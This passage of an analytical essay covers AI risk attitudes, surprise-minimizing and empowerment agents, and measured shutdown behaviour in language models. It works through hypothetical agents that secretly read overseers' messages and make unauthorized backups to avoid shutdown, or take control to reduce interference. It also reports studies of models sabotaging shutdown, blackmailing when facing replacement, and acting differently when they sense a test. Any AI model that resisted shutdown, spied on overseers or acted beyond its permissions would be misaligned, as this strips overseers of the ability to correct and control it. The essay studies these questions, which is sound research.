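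In the three-option case, suppose Seize is unavailable and the agent can secretly read its overseers' messages. There is a 10% chance that the overseers will decide to shut it down, and a backup saves it nine times out of ten. The messages reveal the decision while there is still time to make a backup, so an agent that reads them makes a backup if the overseers have decided to shut it down and complies otherwise. For a risk-neutral agent, this plan is worth 98.56 units and making a backup regardless is worth 94.06, so access to the messages is worth 4.5 units. A maxmin agent that knows only that the chance of a shutdown decision is between 2% and 30% would give up nothing to learn the exact chance, but up to 3.5 units to read the messages.

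The risk of being caught can deter both agents. If discovery guarantees shutdown, the risk-neutral agent reads the messages only when it thinks the chance of discovery is below about 4.6%. Suppose the true chance could be anything from zero to 8%. An expected-utility maximizer that averages these to 4% will read the messages, while a maxmin agent with otherwise identical beliefs plans for 8% and won't. Ambiguity aversion protects the overseers' privacy here, though the maxmin agent still makes an unauthorized backup.

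Overseers could remove the motive for spying by telling the agent what they had decided. The agent would then make a backup in only 10% of cases instead of every time. But those are the cases in which the overseers want to switch it off, so they would still succeed only 1% of the time. Advance notice makes the agent easier to switch off only if it also removes the opportunity or the reason to make a backup.

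## Making the environment predictable by controlling it

An agent that can't predict its overseers can avoid them or try to find out what they will do. It can also change its surroundings so that there is less to predict, for instance by making it harder for other people to interfere.

### What an agent would pay to lower ε

Suppose an agent can choose between outcomes worth 0, 50 and 100. As in the hub example, an adversary overrides its choice with probability ε. The agent would pick 100 and the adversary would pick 0, so the choice has an expected value of 100(1 − ε). Each percentage point of ε lowers that value by one unit, so the agent would give up to 15 units to cut ε from 20% to 5%.

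This amount is smaller if the override picks at random, because the agent then gets 50 on average when it loses control. It can also be smaller if the agent has a refuge where it can take the outcome worth 50 without interference. The agent retreats there when ε is above 50%, so further increases in ε don't hurt it.

| Current ε | Most it would pay to cut ε to 5% | Same, with a refuge worth 50 | Same, if the override is random |
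|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 55 | 45 | 27.5 |
| 100% | 95 | 45 | 47.5 |

If ε could be anything from 0 to 40%, a maxmin agent plans for 40% and would give up as many as 35 units to cut ε to 5%. An agent that averages the possibilities to 20% would give up at most 15. As with the unknown probabilities earlier, the maxmin agent would give up nothing just to learn the true ε.

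Reducing ε is also worth more to the agent when its plan is longer. If a plan has ten steps and one override at any step leads to the outcome worth 0, cutting ε from 5% to 1% is worth about 31 units, compared with 4 for a one-step plan.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) uses a similar model, in which an adversary takes over with a fixed probability and performs the worst possible action. Because the probability is fixed, the agent can only learn to limit the damage, perhaps by keeping away from ledges. An AI system able to disable its overseers' controls could also change the probability.

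### Training an agent to avoid surprise

Other researchers have made predictability the agent's goal. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, introduced surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning. During each episode, the agent keeps a running model p of how common different states have been so far. Its reward for reaching state s is

r(s) = log p(s)

A state to which the model assigns a probability of 80% earns −0.22, and one with a probability of 1% earns −4.6. Maximizing the total reward pushes down the entropy of the states the agent visits. Entropy measures unpredictability and is lowest when the agent stays in one state. The agent still simply maximizes expected reward. It gives no extra weight to bad outcomes, and a state that is reliably terrible for people can earn as much as one that is reliably good.

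Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disorderly if the agent does nothing useful. In a small version of *Tetris*, blocks pile up. In two *Doom* scenarios, enemies throw fireballs. In others, a simulated humanoid has to stay on a cliff, a treadmill or a pedestal. They compared their agent with two novelty-seeking methods and with an agent trained on the real task reward.

The surprise-minimizing agent learned to play *Tetris* without losing, about as well as the agent trained to avoid losing. It also learned to dodge fireballs, and the humanoids it controlled fell less often. The novelty-seekers built ever more varied piles of blocks and made the humanoid jump off the cliff. In *Tetris*, the estimated entropy was 5.2 for the surprise-minimizer, 17.1 for random play and 18.6 for a novelty-seeker. But the method doesn't always reduce entropy, its own measure of success. In the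 Atari game *River Raid*, the surprise-minimizer's entropy was slightly higher than that of random play (274.9 against 269.1).

These agents didn't automatically try to survive. In *Doom*, they learned to end the episode as soon as possible because the next one would start in a similar state, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, the researchers kept the episode going after a loss to discourage the agent from quickly stacking pieces in a single tower and ending the game. Whether a surprise-minimizer avoids shutdown may therefore depend on what it expects to follow, and it may even seek shutdown if it expects a familiar restart.

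The same reward can have mundane uses. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a small amount of it to the main reward in an energy simulation, which made energy use steadier.

### Controlling what the agent can't see

An agent that sees only part of its environment can avoid surprise by looking away. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to close this loophole with a method called intrinsic control via information capture (IC2). Their agent learns a model of the world that includes things out of view, and its reward depends on its beliefs about the world rather than what it currently sees. In their illustration, an agent that loses sight of a goat first finds it, then builds a fence around it.

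An agent can be certain about the world without keeping it unchanged. Suppose a particle spends half its time in each of two cells. An agent that watches the particle always knows where it is, but the agent's belief changes whenever the particle moves. Only stopping the particle makes the belief both certain and constant.

One of their rewards, "niche creation", is the average of log q̄ under the agent's current belief q, where q̄ is its average belief over the episode so far. The IC2 reward adds the entropy of the current belief, to encourage exploration. In the particle example, measured in bits, the rewards settle at these values:

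| What the agent does | Uncertainty about the particle | Niche-creation reward | IC2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Watches | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Stops it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards favour stopping the particle over watching it. But in this example the IC2 reward is just as high for an agent that never looks, since its ignorance never changes. The formula alone doesn't rule out hiding, so it matters what trained agents do.

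Rhinehart and colleagues tested this in three environments: a world with an empty "dark" room and a "busy" room of moving particles, which the agent could freeze by tagging them; a 3D room with a bouncing box; and a *Doom* arena with approaching monsters. They trained each method three times and tested each trained agent on 50 episodes. Agents trained with the original surprise-minimizing method, which used only current observations, often hid in the dark room. An agent rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them. The IC2 agent found and froze them, and it reliably shot the monsters. On several tasks it performed nearly as well as agents given privileged information.

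One variant trapped the box between itself and a wall. The niche-creation agent in *Doom* shot the monsters it could see, then kept looking at the area it had just cleared, so an agent can combine control with withdrawal.

The idea came partly from Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules and so gains the ability to do work. Rhinehart and colleagues expect an agent that creates order to gain a similar ability to control its environment, though they call the analogy informal. They warn that robots trained this way would probably learn to trap or disable each other. They add that an agent among living things might trap or destroy them unless cooperation seemed a better way to avoid future uncertainty.

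### Later experiments

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built two small environments that call for opposite behaviour. In one, butterflies fly about at random, and an agent trained to minimize surprise learned to catch them because fewer butterflies meant less variety. In the other, an unchanging maze, it stood still. Their own agent learns to minimize or maximize surprise, whichever moves the entropy further from what random actions produce, so it is in effect rewarded for influencing the entropy in either direction.

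In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) repeated the comparison with 15 training runs per method. Their agent, PRIME, is rewarded for learning how its environment works and penalized for randomness it can't learn to predict.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
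| Random movement | 2.29 | 0% |
| Surprise-minimizing | 2.71 | 1% |
| Novelty-seeking (RND) | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |

The surprise-minimizer did only a little better than random movement in the world designed to suit it, and a novelty-seeker did better in both worlds. PRIME's success rate in the maze later fell to about 4%, so curiosity can delay withdrawal without preventing it. Furutanpey and Dustdar's theory predicts this decline for an agent with nothing left to learn in the maze.

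### Risk and ambiguity in active inference

These methods draw on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which describes living things as keeping surprise low over the long run. Active inference, the theory of action based on it, scores each plan by its expected free energy, where lower is better:

G = D(expected observations, preferred observations) + the average, over expected states, of H(observations given the state)

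D measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they match. H is entropy. Active inference calls the first term "risk" and the second "ambiguity", but neither word has its usual economic meaning. *Normative active inference* (2025), which applies the theory to AI governance, describes an agent that minimizes risk as moving towards outcomes that "rank higher in their preferences".

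In a hypothetical example, an agent's preferred distribution has it finding food 90% of the time. Each option leads to one known state, such as being in the forest, and chance then determines whether the agent finds food.

| Option | Chance of food | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in a dark room | 0% | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Forage in the forest | 70% | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
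| Keep an open farm | 90% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Keep a guarded farm | 100% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

The open farm matches the agent's preferences exactly, but the agent chooses the guarded one because its outcome is certain. This tendency to seek extra control depends on how the designers set up the model. According to *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), the ambiguity term appears only when the agent can't observe the whole state. If we treat the food as part of a state that the agent sees directly, only the risk term remains, and the agent chooses the open farm.

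*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows that expected free energy can also be written as the negative of the sum of expected information gain and a term for how well observations fit the agent's preferences. An agent that minimizes it therefore has a reason to explore. But *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) proves that this reason comes from the non-standard way researchers defined expected free energy, not from extending free energy into the future. We therefore can't assume that an agent will become curious just because it dislikes surprise.

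### The dark-room problem

An agent that only wants to avoid surprise should, it seems, find a dark, empty room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that because animals don't do this, perception and action must have other purposes besides reducing surprise.

Friston, Chris Thornton and Andy Clark answered this objection in 2012. They argued that surprise is always relative to a model of the world, and that an animal's model includes expectations about its own life. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* states this formally. The agent minimizes H[S|m], its long-term surprise given its model m, rather than H[S], the entropy of its states. An animal that expects to be fed and hydrated would find starving in a dark room very surprising, though *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might not mind the room.

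The table above illustrates the answer, since the dark room scores worst. If the agent preferred to find food only 10% of the time, the room would score 0.11 and foraging 1.64, so the agent would hide. The answer explains why animals leave dark rooms, but it does so by building their needs into what they expect. Animals get those expectations from evolution, and an AI system gets them from its designers or its training. The original surprise-minimizing agent starts each episode without any such expectations, so the answer gives it no reason to leave the dark room.

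Designers can supply some of an agent's expectations. When Berseth and colleagues started the agent's memory with pictures of a checkerboard pattern, it arranged its *Tetris* blocks to look more like that pattern. An AI system that expected to keep running would presumably try to avoid shutdown, as an animal tries to avoid dehydration. If it expected people to correct it, it would find it surprising if they no longer could.

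### Empowerment

Empowerment, which came up earlier in the experiments with assistants and bystanders, measures how much an agent could influence what it later observes. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) treats the world as a communication channel from the agent's actions to later states. In the version based on observations, empowerment is the channel's capacity:

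empowerment = the maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later observations)

I is mutual information, the number of bits that the observations reveal about the actions. Empowerment is 2 bits if four buttons each reliably turn on a different light, and 0 if the lights flash at random whatever the agent presses. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) used a similar measure as the only reward for agents on several standard control problems.

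Empowerment and predictability can conflict. A sealed room where nothing changes is perfectly predictable but gives the agent no empowerment. The room with four buttons can be just as predictable if the agent always presses the same one, yet the agent keeps its 2 bits of empowerment because it could press any of the four. Rhinehart and colleagues similarly distinguish the control an agent could have over its observations from the control it actually has over its environment. In their tests, an agent trained to maximize empowerment didn't try to control the moving objects.

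An empowerment maximizer won't lock itself in a dark room, but it has a reason to resist shutdown, because its actions would have no effect afterward. It also has a reason to lower ε, the chance of an override. In the opening example, where an override always leads to the outcome worth 0, its empowerment falls from 1.58 bits with no override to 1.39 bits at ε = 5% and 1.05 bits at 20%.

These figures would be the same if the override always led to the outcome worth 100, because empowerment doesn't depend on what the outcomes are worth. A maxmin agent would give up nothing to remove this helpful override. But an empowerment maximizer has as much incentive to remove a helpful override as to remove a hostile one, so making overseers more benevolent wouldn't weaken that incentive.

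### Withdrawing, cooperating or taking control

For an agent that cares about outcomes, the best way to deal with unpredictable people depends on what it gives up under each approach. Suppose a maxmin agent faces the original three outcomes and can't rule out an ε of 60%. It can withdraw to the refuge worth 50, cooperate and leave people able to override it, or give up 20 units to try to cut ε to 5%, at the risk that people catch it and leave it with the outcome worth 0.

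| Situation | Withdraw | Cooperate | Take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People might choose 0; 10% chance of being caught | 50 | 40 | 65.5 |
| People would never choose below 50; 10% chance of being caught | 50 | 70 | 67.8 |
| People might choose 0; 30% chance of being caught | 50 | 40 | 46.5 |

Withdrawal sacrifices the least when the agent can get most of what it wants without other people. Cooperation works best when the agent can count on people not to do their worst. Institutions can help by publishing rules for when they will intervene and keeping to them. Control is the better strategy when people are unreliable and can't easily detect or resist the attempt. It is likely to be easier for a stronger agent, which is why critics worry most about very capable systems taking over to reduce variance.

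People's reliability protects them less from an agent that values predictability for its own sake, because a colleague who can't act at all is more predictable than one who keeps promises. Such an agent cooperates only if restraining people would take too much effort or make them harder to predict.

The experiments don't show how often an agent would choose cooperation, because their environments contained no one to cooperate with. Particles and boxes can't make promises or retaliate when an agent freezes them. The *Doom* monsters fight back, but the agent can't negotiate with them. The design of the tests also largely determined whether the agent withdrew or took control. *Tetris* gave the agent nowhere to retreat, so it had to control the blocks, while nothing in the maze moved, so standing still was enough.

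The episodes were short too, at 100 to 500 steps in the particle, box and *Doom* tests, and the agents started each one with a fresh record of what was familiar. They could not spend years building up money or influence to keep their surroundings stable. Berseth and colleagues also note that what the agent observes strongly affects its behaviour. An office robot that tracked only room temperature might learn to keep the windows shut, but if it tracked everyone's movements, it might learn to lock the doors.

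## Risk attitudes and shutdown behaviour measured in language models

The agents discussed so far mostly follow rules that somebody chose for them. Nobody writes a utility function into a large language model, so researchers have to infer its attitude to risk from its choices. They have also trained models to be more cautious and tested whether models let people switch them off.

### How models choose between gambles

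*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models with a method from experimental economics. Each model chooses between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs, and the researchers vary the sure amount to find where the model switches, which is called its certainty equivalent. The further this falls below the gamble's average payoff, the more risk-averse the model is.

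One test varied the stakes of a gamble that paid either half or one and a half times its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows the share of the average payoff that six models would give up for certainty. The last three rows, calculated for comparison, are for ideal agents that own nothing else.

| Model or utility function | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
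| Qwen3-8B, Llama 4 Maverick | Under 4% | Under 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Square-root utility | 7% | 7% |
| Log utility | 13% | 13% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 1% | 50% |

The four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose, while the two open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral. None was nearly as cautious as the CARA agent, which would give up 43% at an average of only $1,000. At $10 million, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about as much as a log agent, which would attempt a takeover at poor odds if the prize were large enough. But unlike a log agent, they became more cautious as the stakes rose, so we can't tell from this test whether their utility has a ceiling.

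Mikaelson and colleagues aren't sure why the frontier models behave this way. The models may have picked up the pattern from people, who also become more cautious when more is at stake, or developers may have made them cautious by training them to behave well. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) gives some support to the second explanation. The study covered 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion.

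Newer models are less cautious at small stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues offered a series of OpenAI models a choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game. GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, and GPT-5.6 refused a sure 9 tokens but accepted 10, so it was effectively risk-neutral. Its 9.5 is the midpoint of those two offers.

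They suspect that newer models simply calculate the expected value and pick the larger number. Older models could usually do the calculation too, but more often let the details of the situation override it. Among answers that chose the higher expected value, the share that ignored the situation altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A nearly risk-neutral answer may therefore reflect how a model solves arithmetic puzzles more than how it would treat its own resources. But GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't always follow this procedure, since it gave up 8% at $10 million.

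When crossing a threshold had a stated, ruinous consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized, some models treated the threshold as one they must not cross. Rewording the question hardly changed their answers. A model that saw its own shutdown the same way might give up a lot to avoid it, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Gambles over computing power and autonomy

Some of the tests involved resources that an AI system might want for itself. In one, the tokens determined how many extra GPU cores the model would receive. In another, they determined how strongly developers would steer its later answers towards being helpful. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences or to money for a human user, nearly always by becoming more cautious. The ninth, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to none of them. The researchers can't tell whether any model believed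 the consequences were real.

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were also more cautious with a person's tokens than with their own. Offered a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, Claude Opus 5 switched to a guaranteed amount at about 8.0 tokens when choosing for a person, 9.1 when choosing for itself and 9.5 when choosing for another AI. Kimi K3 switched at 7.8 for a person and 9.6 for itself. A developer who tested a model only with users' money could overestimate how careful it would be with its own.

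In the scenario closest to the question of power, models chose between two rules for how many of every 100 decisions they could make without human review. One rule set a fixed number. The other gave an even chance of 80 or 10, an average of 45. In sample answers, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a fixed 34 because the average of 45 was higher. Claude Opus 5 accepted a fixed 14, explaining that oversight catches errors it might not notice itself.

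Opus 5's choice looks like caution leading to restraint, but it explained the choice by the value of oversight, not by diminishing returns to autonomy. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not give a model's real reasons. The sure option also had more oversight on average, so a cautious model and a model that respects oversight would both choose it. In the three-option case, the safer option for the agent is the unauthorized backup, so only the cautious model would choose it.

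Opus 5 also gave the least stable answers of the four frontier models in the stability tests, although the paper's text describes them as more stable. Showing it all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved its switching point by about 1.5 tokens but had no effect on the other three models.

Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. They describe it as extremely risk-averse, but the refusals are weak evidence of that, because risk aversion shouldn't depend on the order of the options. Opus 5.5 refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

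All these gambles had even odds, whereas a takeover attempt might offer a small chance of an enormous gain. The models were also given the odds, so the results don't show how they respond to ambiguity. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) comes a little closer to testing this. It compares 20 models with human participants, and in some tests the models had to rely on experience instead of stated odds. But a model that has seen many past results may be able to estimate the odds well, which an AI system facing unfamiliar overseers could not do.

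### Training caution with small sums

Thornley and MacAskill's proposal requires caution learned with small sums to hold when the prize is enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, of which Thornley is a co-author, tests this on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, using CARA with α = 0.01 as the target. They then offered it astronomical prizes, many times larger than the world economy. These are the headline results:

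| Method | What the researchers did | Chose the safe option |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trained the model to imitate worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training | Did the same, but included questions with equally good options | 70% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Trained the model to prefer cautious answers to risk-neutral ones | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adjusted the model's internal activity as it answered | 39% |

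The researchers found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta. They also trained a separate model to score answers, and it ranked cautious reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, so recognizing a cautious answer is evidently much easier than giving one consistently.

Even a 70% success rate is a poor safeguard. If a model faced ten such choices and had an independent 30% chance of taking the risky option each time, it would have only about a 3% chance of choosing safely every time. The researchers say the method isn't yet reliable enough to depend on.

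The benchmark's safe option is called "Cooperate" and its risky one "Rebel", but the model is shown only two lotteries, with no mention of deceiving anyone or seizing control. A model might therefore choose the risky lottery and still refuse to harm people, or choose the safe one and still make an unauthorized backup.

### Training a cautious character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), again including Thornley, tried describing a character instead of demonstrating answers. They wrote 12 versions of a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am content with enough", together with the CARA formula. One copy of the model, the teacher, had the constitution in its instructions. A second copy, the student, answered 960 questions about everyday decisions under uncertainty without seeing it. Training then made the student's answers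 more like those the teacher would give. None of the questions used the benchmark's format, a menu of options with numerical odds.

The experiments used four models with between 9 and 31 billion parameters. The next table shows how often each model chose the safe option, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last column gives the best result for the same model from supervised fine-tuning, tie training or DPO.

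| Model | Before training | Best trained character | Constitution in the prompt | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 89% |

Every model could behave as the constitution described when it was in the model's instructions, but only the two Gemma models learned to do so without it. Choosing the best of 12 constitutions also makes the method look more effective than it typically is. On Gemma-4-31B, the average over all 12 was about 69%.

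Small differences in the constitutions had large effects. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than instructions about what to do in a given situation. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format by hiding the choice inside a larger piece of work, having the model act through a software tool, replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely", or asking the model to divide a budget. In these formats, the best of the trained characters on the two Qwen models made the cautious choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the other methods. On the Gemma models, the best of the other methods did better than character training.

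Some models took too much risk and others too little. When asked to divide a budget, Qwen models trained on worked answers usually put all of it into the gamble. The Gemma-4-31B character was far too cautious with the same budget, and in a separate test it turned down all 64 favourable gambles, which a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would have accepted.

Too much caution can also make an agent prefer a small theft to a larger but less certain payment, as *Risk-Averse AIs* warned. In the benchmark's lotteries representing this choice, the best character on Gemma-4-31B chose "Steal" about 38% of the time, up from 18% before training. "Steal" is only a label for a lottery, but the increase suggests that developers could train away one temptation while strengthening another.

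The same model chose the safe option much more often when the stakes were GPU-hours (81%, up from 23%), but its choices hardly changed when the stakes were lives saved or a user's money. This may not be a failure, because under the constitution the model should apply its caution only to its own resources and follow users' preferences when dealing with theirs.

### Whether models let people shut them down

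The best-known shutdown experiments use models that are now several generations old. In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they continued. In an early round, the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, but OpenAI's o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. In later tests of more models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, interference reached 97% in some conditions.

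The rate depended heavily on how clearly the instructions told the model to allow shutdown and how strongly they suggested that its survival was at stake. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it came in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came in the user's message.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed that the models may have misjudged which of two conflicting instructions mattered more, a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the two researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade's researchers also point to training, since a model rewarded for getting around obstacles may treat a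 shutdown as another obstacle.

Also in 2025, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they learned that someone planned to replace them. In one version, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. In another version, the model considered whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. Rates from artificial scenarios therefore don't predict how often a deployed model would resort to blackmail, and a low rate isn't reassuring if the model recognized the test.

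If the models Palisade tested resisted shutdown to complete their tasks, they resemble Omohundro's chess robot, which avoids shutdown without any dislike of risk. They were also told that the shutdown was coming, so the experiment can't show whether they would take precautions against a shutdown that was only possible, as the agent does when it chooses Insure.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* focuses on shutdowns that would prevent a catastrophe, which gives a further reason for doubt. A model that finishes a maths problem against instructions has disobeyed, but the extra answers would harm nobody. It might still stop if it understood that people's lives depended on it. But developers also need systems that obey ordinary shutdown requests, because a system may not recognize the danger behind the request.

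### Measuring caution and power-seeking together

The lottery and shutdown results don't show whether cautious models are more likely to protect themselves. Mikaelson and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their risk profiles predict behaviour such as breaking safety rules. Comparing released models wouldn't answer the question. Opus 5, for example, is unusually cautious about gambles and also describes oversight favourably, but its training could have produced the two traits separately.

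Dhoot and colleagues come closer because, in addition to gambles, they gave their trained models questionnaires about power, wealth and survival. They report modest changes in power-seeking, little change in wealth-seeking, and changes in survival instinct that varied by model.

These scores are hard to interpret. A control character trained to think "There is no such thing as enough for me" had the lowest wealth-seeking score on all four models. Another, devoted to a small town's mineral collection, had the highest scores for both wealth-seeking and power-seeking. The scoring may be reversed, or the questions may measure something else, so the results can't yet support either hypothesis about caution.

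The clearest side effect was that the preference for immediate rewards increased on average in all four models. A short-sighted agent would have less reason to build up power for later, as in Salamon's example of an AI that cares only about the next second. But this score comes from the same set of questionnaires, so it needs the same check.

A direct test would train several versions of one model, including one that is risk-neutral, one with CARA utility, one with log utility and one with an unrelated character. After checking each version's attitude to risk on new gambles, researchers would give it a simulated job with a budget of 100 units, of which it would keep 20 after a shutdown. It could secretly spend 10 units on protection that lowered the chance of shutdown by ten percentage points. If it did, it would end up with 90 units if it kept running and 10 after a shutdown.

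If the versions cared only about their expected utility from units, they would behave as follows:

| Version | Chance of shutdown falls from 10% to 0 | Chance falls from 90% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Refuses | Refuses |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | Buys | Refuses |
| Log utility | Buys | Refuses |

A version that bought the protection in both cases would have some other motive, such as a strong preference for finishing its task. One that refused in both cases despite its CARA or log training might be avoiding actions it wasn't authorized to take. The researchers could test this by offering the same protection with permission. If the model then bought it only when shutdown was unlikely, that would show that the model was cautious and had refused earlier because it lacked permission.

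Ambiguity needs a separate comparison. Suppose a model would lose 80 units if it were shut down, and it can give up 20 units for protection that removes all risk of shutdown. The model knows only that the risk is between 2% and 30%. A risk-neutral agent that averages the possibilities to 16% values the protection at 12.8 units, so it refuses. A maxmin agent that also values each unit equally plans for a 30% risk and values the protection at 24 units, so it accepts.

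The researchers would need about 300 independent runs per version to have a good chance of detecting a rise in purchases from 20% to 30%. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because models trained the same way can turn out differently. And they would have to keep the models from recognizing the test, which will get harder as models improve.
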